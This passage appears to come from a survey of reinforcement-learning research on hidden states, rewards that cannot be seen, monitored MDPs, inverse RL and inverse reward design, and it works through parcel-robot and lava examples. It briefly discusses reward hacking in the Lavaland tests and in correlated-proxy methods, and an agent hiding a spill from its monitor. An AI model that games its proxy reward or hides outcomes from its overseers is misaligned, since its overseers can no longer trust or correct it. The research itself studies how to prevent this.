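The agent usually inferred far fewer states than the environment had, and did about as well or better with them. Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues later compared it with other methods on 12 problems in *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2012). The agent also outperformed U-Tree, though every method struggled with the largest problems, which had more than 800 states.

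The designer still has to supply the actions and the possible observations, and the experiments also assumed a known set of possible reward values. Innes and Lascarides object to the inferred states because they have no meaning that a person would recognise. A robot might learn that parcels arrive damaged in "state 7", but it couldn't ask anyone why. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept part of this, writing that hidden variables "cannot be thought of as 'real' world-states". They aim to predict well, and they note that it isn't clear what the real state would be in a case such as medicine, where a patient's state could mean a list of symptoms or a complete molecular description.

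### States that people can read

Some robots learn states made up of predicates, which are statements about objects that are either true or false, such as "the box is open". In *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), a robot adds predicates to its model after it fails at a task. Each candidate predicate comes with a rule for which actions make it true or false, and the robot trains a classifier to recognise when the predicate is true, consistent with that rule. It discards candidates whose classifiers are too inaccurate. From the rest, it repeatedly picks the one that most improves a planning score, and it learns new descriptions of its actions in terms of the predicates it keeps.

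This resembles U-Tree, but the criterion is usefulness for planning instead of difference in reward. It could share some of U-Tree's weaknesses. Adding one predicate at a time can miss two predicates that are useful only together, and the method might leave out a predicate that doesn't help with the present tasks but would help with later ones.

*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that when a neural network defines a predicate, it can be difficult to say what the predicate means physically. Much the same objection applies to the infinite model. Other robots use a language model that can also interpret images. In *TANDEM* (2026), the model invents predicates, each with a name and definition in English, then checks them against what the camera shows. If the robot can't open a box itself, it can plan to have a person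 open it by remote control, check that "IsOpen(box)" is now true, and carry on.

A person can read and correct these definitions, but the robot may still apply them wrongly. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules* warns that such models can be unreliable when they evaluate a logically complex statement in one step. It proposes building complex predicates from simpler ones that the model can check separately, and combining its confidence in each. The robot in TANDEM also has to detect an object before it can check whether the object is open or apply any other predicate to it.

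## Acting when some rewards can never be seen

Most of the agents described so far could see every reward they earned, but in many real tasks some rewards are hidden. In a medical trial, the reward is the patient's health, which takes expensive tests to measure. A household robot may get feedback only when its owner is at home. The agent still has to act, and its choice depends on what it assumes about the rewards it has not seen.

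### Rewards known only within bounds

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which gives a reward of 5, and action B, which gives an unknown reward between 0 and 20. If the agent compares the worst outcomes, it picks A, because B might give 0. It could instead compare regrets, where the regret of a choice is how much more the best action would have given. The largest possible regret is 15 for picking A, if B is worth 20, and 5 for picking B, if B is worth 0. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret therefore picks B.

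Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this second rule, called minimax regret, to whole policies. The designer supplies a set of possible reward functions, for instance by giving an upper and a lower bound for each state and action. The agent then picks the policy π that minimises

max over r of [ V*(r) − V(π, r) ]

where r is any reward function in the set, V(π, r) is the value of the policy under r, and V*(r) is the value of the best policy for r. A low reward counts against a policy only if some other policy would have done better.

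The worst-case rule is easier to compute than minimax regret. With separate bounds for each reward, the agent can set every reward to its lowest value and solve an ordinary MDP. This doesn't work for minimax regret, because the reward function that gives a policy its highest regret depends on which other policy it is compared with. Regan and Boutilier could compute minimax regret exactly only for small problems and used an approximation for larger ones.

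They aimed to reduce the number of questions a person has to answer about the reward. The program always asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its bounds. For action B, it would first ask whether the reward is at least 10. A "yes" settles the choice in favour of B. After a "no", it would ask whether the reward is at least 5, and either answer settles the choice, so the agent never learns B's exact reward.

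To decide which reward to ask about, the program multiplies the width of each reward's bounds by how often a relevant policy would collect that reward. In 20 random MDPs with 50 state-action pairs each, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. The bounds still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty about the reward did not affect which policy was best. In a larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, the program asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. When it used the worst-case rule to guide its questions, it asked about 68% of them and found worse policies.

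### Paying to see a reward

An agent that can question a person can ask about situations it has never been in, but in active reinforcement learning the agent can see only the reward for the action it has just chosen. It loses a fixed amount of reward each time it looks, and it receives the reward for its action whether it looks or not. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which evaluating each patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, two treatments look almost equally good, and the researchers have to decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

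The optimism of R-MAX fails here because an optimistic agent has no reason to give up anything to see a reward whose value it already assumes. Suppose the reward for crossing the parcel robot's tile is either always 0 or always −2, with equal probability, and the robot must give up 2 units of reward to see which. An optimistic robot assumes 0, so it values the tile route at 9 and crosses without checking. If the reward is −2, the robot earns 7 on every delivery instead of the 8.1 it would have earned on the safe route, and it never discovers its mistake.

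A better robot would calculate what the information is worth. The tile route is worth 8 on average, so crossing and looking once leaves the robot 2.1 worse off than taking the safe route. It has an even chance of discovering a route worth 0.9 more than the safe one, for an average gain of 0.45 on each later delivery. Looking is therefore worthwhile if the robot has at least five deliveries left after this one.

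*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) shows that when there is only one state, the agent should look at rewards for a while and then stop for good. If it doesn't look on one step, it knows no more on the next and has less time left to use what it might learn. The paper also shows that this problem is harder than the usual one, since the worst-case total loss over n steps grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when looking carries no penalty. Over a million steps, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants. An ordinary agent loses little by comparing two actions that are nearly as good as each other, but here each look adds the same loss however close the actions are.

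With more than one state, the agent also has to choose which rewards to look at. The opening position in chess occurs once in every game, so a reward for reaching it could not affect any decision. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two chains of states. In one, the agent has no choice until the last step, so it should look only at the rewards for that step. In the other, the first choice commits the agent to one of two paths, so it needs to know the rewards along both. Their algorithm simulates possible futures with and without looking at the rewards, and chose almost as well as possible in small problems.

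### Monitored MDPs

Sometimes an agent can't simply pay to see its reward. It may have to wait for its owner to come home, stay within range of a sensor, or press a switch several rooms away. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this by combining two MDPs. One is the environment, where the agent does its task. The other is the monitor, which decides whether the agent gets to see a reward it has earned. Each step works as follows:

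1. The agent observes the state of the environment and the state of the monitor.
2. It chooses a joint action, which has one part for each, such as washing a plate and asking for feedback.
3. The environment produces a reward for the task, and the monitor produces a reward of its own, often a small penalty for using it.
4. The agent sees the monitor's reward. It sees either the environment's reward or a blank.
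5. Both states change. The monitor's next state can depend on what the agent did in the environment, such as pressing a switch.

The agent has to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including those it does not see. If a robot spills water while its owner is out, it still earns the negative reward that the owner would have given, so it gains nothing by hiding the spill. The theory also assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or a blank.

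An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero can choose a bad policy. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. Moving between A and B gives 2 in one direction and −10 in the other, and moving between B and C gives 1 in one direction and −1 in the other. The agent can turn feedback on or off for each move without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it will go back and forth between A and B, with feedback on only for the move that gives 2. It appears to earn 2 per round trip but loses 8. The best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, which gives 0 per round trip.

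Having the agent learn only from the rewards it sees doesn't solve the problem either. In a small grid, an agent that skipped every blank learned to ask for feedback on every step, at a penalty of 0.2 each time, because it had learned nothing about acting without feedback. The solution is to average the rewards seen for each state and action of the environment, and use that average whenever the monitor shows a blank. Parisi and colleagues prove that this leads to the best policy if the monitor is truthful, the agent can get from any joint state to any other, and every reward is visible in at least some circumstances.

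### When no algorithm can find the best policy

The last of these conditions fails if, for example, one room has no sensor. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can go in three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which.

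This agent can't tell a world with the chest on the left from a world with a snake there, whatever it does. Any algorithm therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. But the best action is to go left in the first and up in the second, so no algorithm can find the best policy in both.

Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if a single policy is best in every world that the agent can't distinguish from the real one. By this definition, a problem with a hidden reward can still be solvable. If every policy crosses a hidden tile on the first step, the tile adds the same amount to all of them and can't change which is best. A hidden reward also can't change which policy is best if its highest possible value is too low to beat a known alternative. Kazemipour and colleagues' claim that a single reward that is never visible makes a problem unsolvable is therefore too broad.

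For unsolvable problems, the goal is the worst-case policy, which does best if every reward that can never be seen takes its lowest possible value. In the example, the agent goes up and takes the gold. This rule also picked action A over action B, and it again leaves only an ordinary MDP to solve. If every reward is sometimes visible, the worst-case policy is the best policy, so one algorithm can aim for it in both kinds of problem. The agent doesn't have to know beforehand which kind it faces, but it must find out which rewards it can see.

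### Optimism, pessimism and separate episodes for looking

Kazemipour and colleagues adapted an optimistic algorithm for ordinary MDPs. Its optimism takes the form of a bonus that shrinks gradually as the agent gains experience. In most episodes, the new algorithm assigns the environment's reward for each state and action as follows:

- If the agent has seen the reward n times, and n is at least one, it uses the average of what it saw plus a bonus of β/√n, where β is a setting.
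- If the agent has never seen the reward, it uses the lowest possible reward, with no such bonus.

In both cases it adds its estimate of the monitor's reward, along with bonuses for its uncertainty about that reward and about where actions lead.

An agent that is optimistic about rewards it has never seen would keep trying actions whose rewards can never be seen, because n stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks. A pessimistic agent would avoid every action whose reward it hasn't seen yet, including those whose rewards it could see with a little effort.

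The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes for looking. In these, the agent ignores the rewards of the task and plans to see rewards it has never seen. It values each attempt by the highest plausible probability that the attempt will reveal the reward. After n attempts that all led to a blank, this probability is

1 − e^(−b/n)

where b is another setting. With b = 3, this is the probability of success at which n failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. It is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually turns to other places. URMAX gives up on undiscovered actions by similar reasoning, but the designer has to tell it how likely each search is to succeed. Here the agent estimates that from its own failures.

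In the proof, all the episodes for looking come at the start. In the experiments, they become rarer over time but never stop, making up about log k of the first k episodes. The base of the logarithm was tuned by hand for each problem. With a base of 1.1, for example, the agent would spend about 97 of its first 10,000 episodes looking.

### The guarantee and the rarest visible reward

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the worst-case policy's value on all but about

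S × A × H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of joint states and joint actions, and H is the length of the longest episode. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward.

If every reward is either always visible or never visible, ρ is 1. If the monitor shows some reward only 5% of the time, ρ is 0.05 and the bound is 20 times as large. The agent would have to try 59 times without seeing a reward before it could rule out, with 95% confidence, that the reward is visible 5% of the time. For a reward visible 0.1% of the time, it would need about 3,000 tries. The hardest rewards to deal with are therefore those that are visible only very rarely. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on 1/ρ in a simpler problem with only one state.

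The bound is far too large to be useful in practice. With the discount of γ = 0.99 used in the experiments, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is 10 billion. Yet the formula may give too small a value for problems with many states, because the number of exploration episodes the proof requires grows with the square of the number of states.

### River Swim, Bottleneck and 48 benchmarks

The experiments compared the new algorithm with Directed-E², the best earlier method for monitored MDPs, from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024). When Directed-E² explores, the agent goes to the joint state and action it has tried least. It therefore presses a button that carries a penalty, which an optimistic agent would never do, but it also visits many combinations that don't matter.

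In River Swim, the agent can swim left or right along a row of states. Swimming left always works, and the left end gives a small reward. Swimming right often fails because of the current, but the right end gives a reward of 1. Every reward is visible, so the problem tests only how well the agent explores. The new algorithm did much better than Directed-E².

Bottleneck is a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1 and a snake worth −10. Some cells have rewards that the agent can never see. A button switches a monitor on and off. While the monitor is on, the agent sees the rewards in all the other cells but loses 0.2 per step. The worst-case policy takes the shortest path to the chest without touching the snake or the cells with hidden rewards, and switches the monitor off if it was on at the start.

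The new algorithm learned this policy, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time while on, though this took longer. Directed-E² kept walking through the hidden cells, partly because its initial reward estimates were random and no observation could correct them for those cells. With pessimistic initial estimates, it would eventually learn the worst-case policy too, but it was still slower than the new algorithm.

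When Kazemipour and colleagues then gave their algorithm a complete model of the 5% monitor, it needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the worst-case policy. The saving is limited because knowing how a monitor works doesn't make it show rewards more often.

They also ran both methods on 48 benchmarks, which combined small environments with different monitors. In some, the agent had to ask whichever expert was present or perform a sequence of monitor actions in the right order. The new algorithm did better on 43 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five.

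None of the 48 benchmarks has a reward that can never be seen, so those results support the exploration method but are not evidence for pessimism. In Bottleneck, the hidden cells actually give −10, the lowest possible reward, so the worst-case policy is also the best policy. The experiments therefore do not show how much the agent loses when a hidden reward is good.

### The price of pessimism

If the treasure chest is on the left, the pessimistic agent still takes the gold every time, which loses it 0.9 with the rewards from Bottleneck. Going left and meeting a snake would lose it 10.1, so an agent using minimax regret would also take the gold. Going left would be better on average only if the agent were at least about 92% sure that the chest was there, so pessimism is reasonable in this case.

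The worst-case policy can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. Suppose the parcel robot's only route crosses a tile whose reward is between −10 and 0 but can never be seen. A delivery is worth 9 plus that reward, and staying put is worth 0. In the worst case, a delivery is worth −1, so a robot that follows this policy never delivers. It could be losing as much as 9 per delivery to avoid a possible loss of 1, so a robot that minimizes its maximum regret would deliver instead.

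The worst-case policy also depends heavily on the lowest possible reward, which the designer has to supply. If the designer raised the robot's lowest possible reward from −10 to −8, a delivery would be worth at least 1, and the robot would start working without having learned anything about the tile.

### Guessing hidden rewards from visible ones

The algorithm keeps separate counts for every state and action, so it works only when there are few enough of them to list. Kazemipour and colleagues suggest replacing the counts with estimates of how familiar a state is, which could extend the algorithm to larger problems. But the algorithm would still treat each hidden reward as completely unknown. For example, a robot that had learned to water plants in one room could not infer that it should water the same kind of plant in another.

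In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) let the robot draw such conclusions by predicting rewards with a neural network. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 cells. Its reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The task has more than 10²¹ states because the plants can be in so many places and conditions.

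In one experiment, the monitor showed rewards only in the left half of the room. The network learned from those rewards, and the robot watered the plants about equally well in both halves. By the definition above, this problem is unsolvable, because the plants on the right might need different treatment. A worst-case policy would have left them all dry. The network succeeded because it treated similar-looking plants the same way, which happened to be correct.

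The next experiment added cacti to the right half, where the robot could not see the penalty of −1 for watering them. Cacti and plants looked different in the robot's input, but the robot watered both at similar rates. Its network had applied what it learned about plants to cacti, which it should not have watered.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The predictions of such networks tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. The planning method repeatedly draws ten of the networks and improves the policy using the one that predicts the lowest value for that policy. A milder version uses the average of the five lowest predictions. Both versions are less pessimistic than assuming the lowest possible reward, because they consider only low rewards that some network predicts.

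They tested this in a room where the robot could see the rewards for plants and cacti on the left, while the right half also contained unfamiliar kinds of plant. With a single network, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The most cautious version did so about 0.8 times. It also watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more often, so its caution did not stop it from watering the plants it knew.

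This method can fail if the networks all make the same mistake. If every network had predicted a positive reward for watering a cactus, even the most cautious version would have watered it. The test was also easier than the one with unseen cacti, because the robot had already seen that some things should not be watered. It measured how often the robot watered the unfamiliar plants, not whether leaving them dry was right.

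## Treating the stated reward as evidence of the intended one

The plant-watering robot watered cacti because it had never seen the penalty for doing so. A designer can create the same problem by writing a reward function without thinking of cacti. The written reward is then only a proxy reward, which may differ from the intended one.

Most agents take the stated reward literally. An agent could instead treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. This is similar to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from people's behaviour. The main difficulty there is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

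### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose an observer watches an expert deliver parcels. She always takes the safe route, worth 8.1, instead of crossing the tile, which would make the delivery worth 9 + r. The observer can conclude that r is at most −0.9, but can't tell whether it is −1 or −1,000, because she would choose the safe route in either case.

The expert's choice has more possible explanations if the observer doesn't know the reward for a delivery. Doubling every reward would not change her choice. Neither would adding 9 to her reward when she reaches the last square before the delivery and subtracting 10 when she leaves it, since 10 one step later is worth 9 now. The delivery itself would then bring her no reward.

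A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every route is then as good as any other. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and suggested choosing one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out zero, but it is only a heuristic. For the parcel expert, it would favour the lowest r allowed, whether or not the tile is that bad.

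An expert who makes mistakes reveals more. Suppose she takes the safe route three times as often as the route over the tile, and the odds of her choosing one route over another are e raised to the difference in value. Then 8.1 − (9 + r) = ln 3, so r is about −2. To calculate r, the observer has to know how much a delivery is worth and how random her choices are.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what stays unknown even with unlimited data from such an expert. The observer can assign any value v(s) to each state, and exactly one reward function then explains the behaviour:

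R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a | s) is how often the expert takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random her choices are. The observer can learn π by watching her but learns nothing about v. With 100 states and four actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers, and the behaviour fixes only 300 of them.

### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity is harmless if the robot only has to find the best policy in the environment where it watched the expert. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that every reward function that fits a noisy expert of this kind has the same best policy there, but that a learned reward function can be useless in other environments.

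Suppose that crossing the tile leaves the robot dry half the time and wet half the time. The expert's choices depend only on the average reward. If that average is −2.5, the rewards for ending up dry and wet could be 0 and −5, or 1,000 and −1,005. In a building where the tile is always dry, crossing it is worth 0 under the first reward function and 1,000 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour can take any value. This holds only when the reward may depend on the state an action leads to.

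Watching the expert in several environments reduces the ambiguity. If she crosses the tile in a building where the safe route takes five steps, 9 + r must be at least 0.9⁴ × 10, or 6.56, so r lies between −2.44 and −0.9. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the expert in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward function up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner choose the environments and shows that a few are enough to remove all the ambiguity that experiments can remove.

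Worse experts can also help narrow down the reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the learner knows how far each person may fall short of the best policy, and keep only the reward functions consistent with everyone's behaviour. The perfect expert never crosses the tile, so their behaviour can't set a lower limit on r. If a second person crosses it and loses at most 2 per delivery by doing so, r must be at least −2.9.

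### What a proxy reward is evidence of

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this kind of inference to a reward function that a designer has written as a proxy for the one she intends. The designer tests a robot in a training environment and adjusts the proxy until the robot behaves well. They assume that she is more likely to choose a proxy the better the robot's resulting behaviour in that environment scores on the intended reward. The proxy is no evidence about situations she didn't consider.

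The reward is a weighted sum of reward features, such as the number of grass squares on the robot's path. The robot knows the proxy's weights and wants to infer the intended weights, w. Its belief after seeing the proxy is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w · φ) / Z(w)

The terms are:

- P(w) is the prior, the probability that the robot gave to the weights w before it saw the proxy.
- φ is the list of average feature totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it follows the proxy. The product w · φ is therefore how good that behaviour is if w is what Alice wants.
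- β is how good Alice is at designing rewards. At zero, the robot learns nothing from the proxy.
- Z(w) is the normalising constant. It adds up exp(β w · φ′) over every proxy that Alice could have written, where φ′ is the list of feature totals which that proxy would have produced.

A small example shows why Z(w) is needed. Suppose the robot can reach its target by crossing one square of grass or by taking two extra steps on dirt, each with a reward of −1. Alice's proxy gives grass −5, so the robot goes round. Suppose also that β is 1, that half of the possible proxies would have sent the robot each way, and that the robot considers three intended rewards for grass equally likely at first:

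| Intended reward for grass | exp(w · φ) | Z(w), as an average | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.135 | 0.071 | 0.49 |
| −3 | 0.135 | 0.093 | 0.37 |
| −1 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.14 |

The second column is the same in every row because the chosen path has no grass on it. The robot learns about grass only by considering the paths that other proxies would have produced. If grass were worth −1, a proxy that sent the robot across it would have served Alice better. The robot concludes that grass is probably worse than two extra steps, but it doesn't take the −5 literally, since a stated value of −3 would have led to the same path.

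Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the way people interpret "some of the apples are red". A listener infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

The constant is hard to compute because the robot must solve a planning problem for every possible proxy to find the behaviour that proxy would have produced. With ten weights and ten possible values for each, the robot must solve 10 billion planning problems. It can reuse the solutions for every w it considers, but real weights can take infinitely many values.

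Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two ways to approximate the sum over proxies. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second sums over paths instead, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot solves the training environment with the proxy, then treats the resulting behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

### Going round the lava

Suppose the robot meets lava, which did not exist in the training environment. Every proxy would have produced a path with zero lava squares, so the weight for lava is multiplied by zero in both w · φ and Z(w) and drops out of the formula. The robot's belief about lava is therefore the same as its prior, whatever weight the proxy gives it.

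A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for a lava square, and crossing one would save two steps. The average reward for lava is 0 and the detour gives −2, so a robot that maximises its average reward goes straight through, as would a robot that took a proxy of 0 literally. A risk-averse planner compares the worst case for lava, −10, with the detour's −2 and goes round.

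The paper's planner samples sets of weights from the robot's belief and finds the path that does best under the worst of them. It can use one worst set for the whole path or a different one at every step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it worked much better in preliminary tests. If half of the sampled sets make any given unfamiliar terrain bad, only one set in 32 makes five such terrains all bad, so a small sample could miss the worst case for a path that crosses all five.

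The worst case also depends on where the designer sets zero. If one of two actions has a total of zero for every feature, its reward is zero under all weights, and the planner will choose the other action only if every sampled set of weights gives it a positive reward. Moving zero to the other action's feature totals would reverse this preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured rewards against a reference point. With the robot's starting position as the reference, the robot tends to stay there when it is unsure. The average feature totals from training worked better, probably because the test maps usually had paths similar to those in training.

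### Lavaland

They tested the method in a grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. There were four versions:

| Version | What the robot perceives | The problem in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The training map did not use the lava indicator |
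| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
| Raw features | 50 numbers per square | Lava has its own pattern of numbers |
| Classifier | The output of a program that recognises dirt, grass and targets | The program has no category for lava |

In the first two versions, the robot with inverse reward design and risk-averse planning touched lava much less often than one that took the proxy reward literally. In the second version, the literal robot sometimes went to squares where only one sensor indicated a target, while the risk-averse robot went to the real target, which both sensors indicated.

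The last two versions are harder because the robot has no indicator for lava. The intended values were 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For the raw features, the experimenters fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of these terrains, so its value for lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as it had with the indicators. The average readings of the three training terrains lie in a plane, which covers only two of the 50 dimensions. Lava's average will usually lie outside this plane, where the training behaviour gives little information about the weights.

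Both robots did worse with the classifier. The program classifies each lava square separately, so mistaking just one of them for a target is enough to attract the robot. If it made this mistake a third of the time, a map with five lava squares would have at least one false target in 87% of cases.

No human designer took part in these experiments. In the first two versions, the proxy was a random reward function, which is a poor substitute for one that someone has adjusted until the robot behaves well.

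### Where the argument can fail

The robot must be able to represent lava as different from what it has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method would probably fail if the robot perceived terrain only as red, green and blue values. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the three values, a yellow target must be worth as much as a red square plus a green one. If the target is worth 1 and green grass is worth −0.2, red lava is worth 1.2. The better the robot knew the rewards for targets and grass, the more certain it would be that lava was better than the target. The robot's hypothesis space would not contain the intended reward, and inverse reward design has no step for detecting this, unlike the method used with the robot arm in the next section.

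The robot's prior also has to include rewards for lava that are low enough to make a detour worthwhile. If the lowest reward that the robot considers possible for a lava square is −1, going through the lava looks better than a detour worth −2, even in the worst case. The worst-case policies for hidden rewards depended on the lowest possible reward in the same way.

Risk aversion creates the opposite problem by making the robot avoid anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The robot has the same belief about gold as about lava, so it avoids both. It would also avoid a new carpet, and if every route had one, it might not move at all.

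The assumption about the designer can even make the robot ignore things she did consider. If Alice gives gold a reward of 100 but her training environment has no gold, the number does not affect the robot's behaviour there, so the robot's belief about gold is the same as if she had written 0. Ignoring the number is reasonable if it is an accident of fitting a reward function, but not if Alice added it on purpose.

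### Asking the designer

A robot that can ask what lava or gold is worth doesn't have to avoid both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the robot ask the designer to choose between reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice is designing a program that buys flights, and she adjusts its proxy reward until it picks a $7 non-stop flight over a $6 flight with a stop. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight while she does this, so she forgets to penalise them, and it later buys one she doesn't want.

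Inverse reward design would correctly leave her opinion of overnight flights uncertain. To learn it, the robot asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. Asking her to compare five possible proxies in pairs can reveal which of 120 rankings is hers, whereas asking only for the best one has just five possible answers.

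The robot picks questions whose answers it can't predict but which Alice can answer reliably. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two problems: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and walking around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five questions, even random questions with few options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did, and well-chosen questions did better still.

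The robot could also learn intended rewards that depended on combinations of features, even though it asked only about simple weighted sums. When it wrongly assumed that the intended reward was also a simple sum, it became confident but still chose badly, the same failure as with the red lava.

These questions share one limit with the original method. Mindermann and colleagues say that the questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava. Every answer depends on behaviour in that environment, where there is no lava to affect it.

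A better set of environments could solve this. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and the robot combines them into one belief about the intended reward. If lava blocks the direct path in one environment, the proxy for that environment has to account for lava. If the robot can avoid the lava with a two-step detour, a proxy that makes it take the detour is evidence that lava is worth less than −2. However, the robot then plans with the average reward under its belief, so it is not especially cautious about anything missing from all the training environments.

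Mindermann and colleagues suggest having the robot design the environments. A robot with a lava indicator could notice that the indicator has never been used and propose a map with lava. But the robot can propose only what it can already describe. If it has just 50 raw numbers for each square, it could generate unfamiliar patterns, but Alice might not recognise any of them as terrain, and the pattern for lava might never come up.

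Another option is to prepare for many possible mistakes in the stated reward without asking about any of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. The robot doesn't have to work out which proxy the designer meant, but someone has to decide how much correlation is sufficient.

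### One unknown tile

Much of the difficulty in all these methods comes from repeated planning. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of it with a method called QVIRL. It learns from an expert's demonstrations and produces a probability distribution over reward functions, but it first estimates the value of each action in each state. It can then calculate the reward from the Bellman equation:

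R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the best action in the next state)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If crossing the parcel robot's tile is worth 7 in total and the next state is worth 10, the tile's reward is 7 − 9 = −2. This takes one subtraction, whereas calculating values from rewards means solving the whole MDP.

One of their experiments closely resembles the lava example. A robot in a small grid knows the reward of every tile except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which doesn't settle whether it should cross the unknown tile. From a corner of the grid, the robot can take a short route to the goal through that tile or a longer route around it.

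With the average reward, going through is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so the robot goes through. A cautious robot that subtracts two standard deviations from the average gets only 2.7 for going through, so it goes round. The choice depends on how cautious the designer makes the robot. If it subtracted one standard deviation instead of two, going through would be worth about 5.35, slightly more than going round, and the robot would go through.

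Bajgar and colleagues tested whether caution improves performance, using 100 random grids of 64 squares. The expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so at least 39 squares had no demonstration. The cautious policies maximised the average return over the worst tenth of plausible reward functions. Scores in the table are measured under the true reward, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the best possible. ValueWalk is a slower and more accurate method, and it also supplied the plausible reward functions for the last column. AVRIL is an earlier fast method.

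| Policy | Score under the true reward | Score in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average reward | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average reward | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average reward | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | −4.1 |

Caution made little difference to the two better methods, and most of the changes were within the margins of error. The paper says that caution lowered the average return of every method, but its figures show a large increase for AVRIL, whose estimates were badly overconfident. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL.

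The last row shows the size of the pot-of-gold problem. The policy that is actually best doesn't avoid squares that the demonstrations didn't cover, so in the worst tenth of cases it scores well below all three cautious policies, and a sufficiently cautious robot would reject it.

QVIRL also works on much larger problems. It learned to play Pong and Space Invaders from raw images about as well as a leading method that gives no measure of uncertainty. It can choose the situations in which to ask for demonstrations, and in a spacecraft-landing game this worked much better than choosing them at random. A robot can treat a proxy as a set of demonstrations, so a method like this might make inverse reward design practical for robots with cameras.

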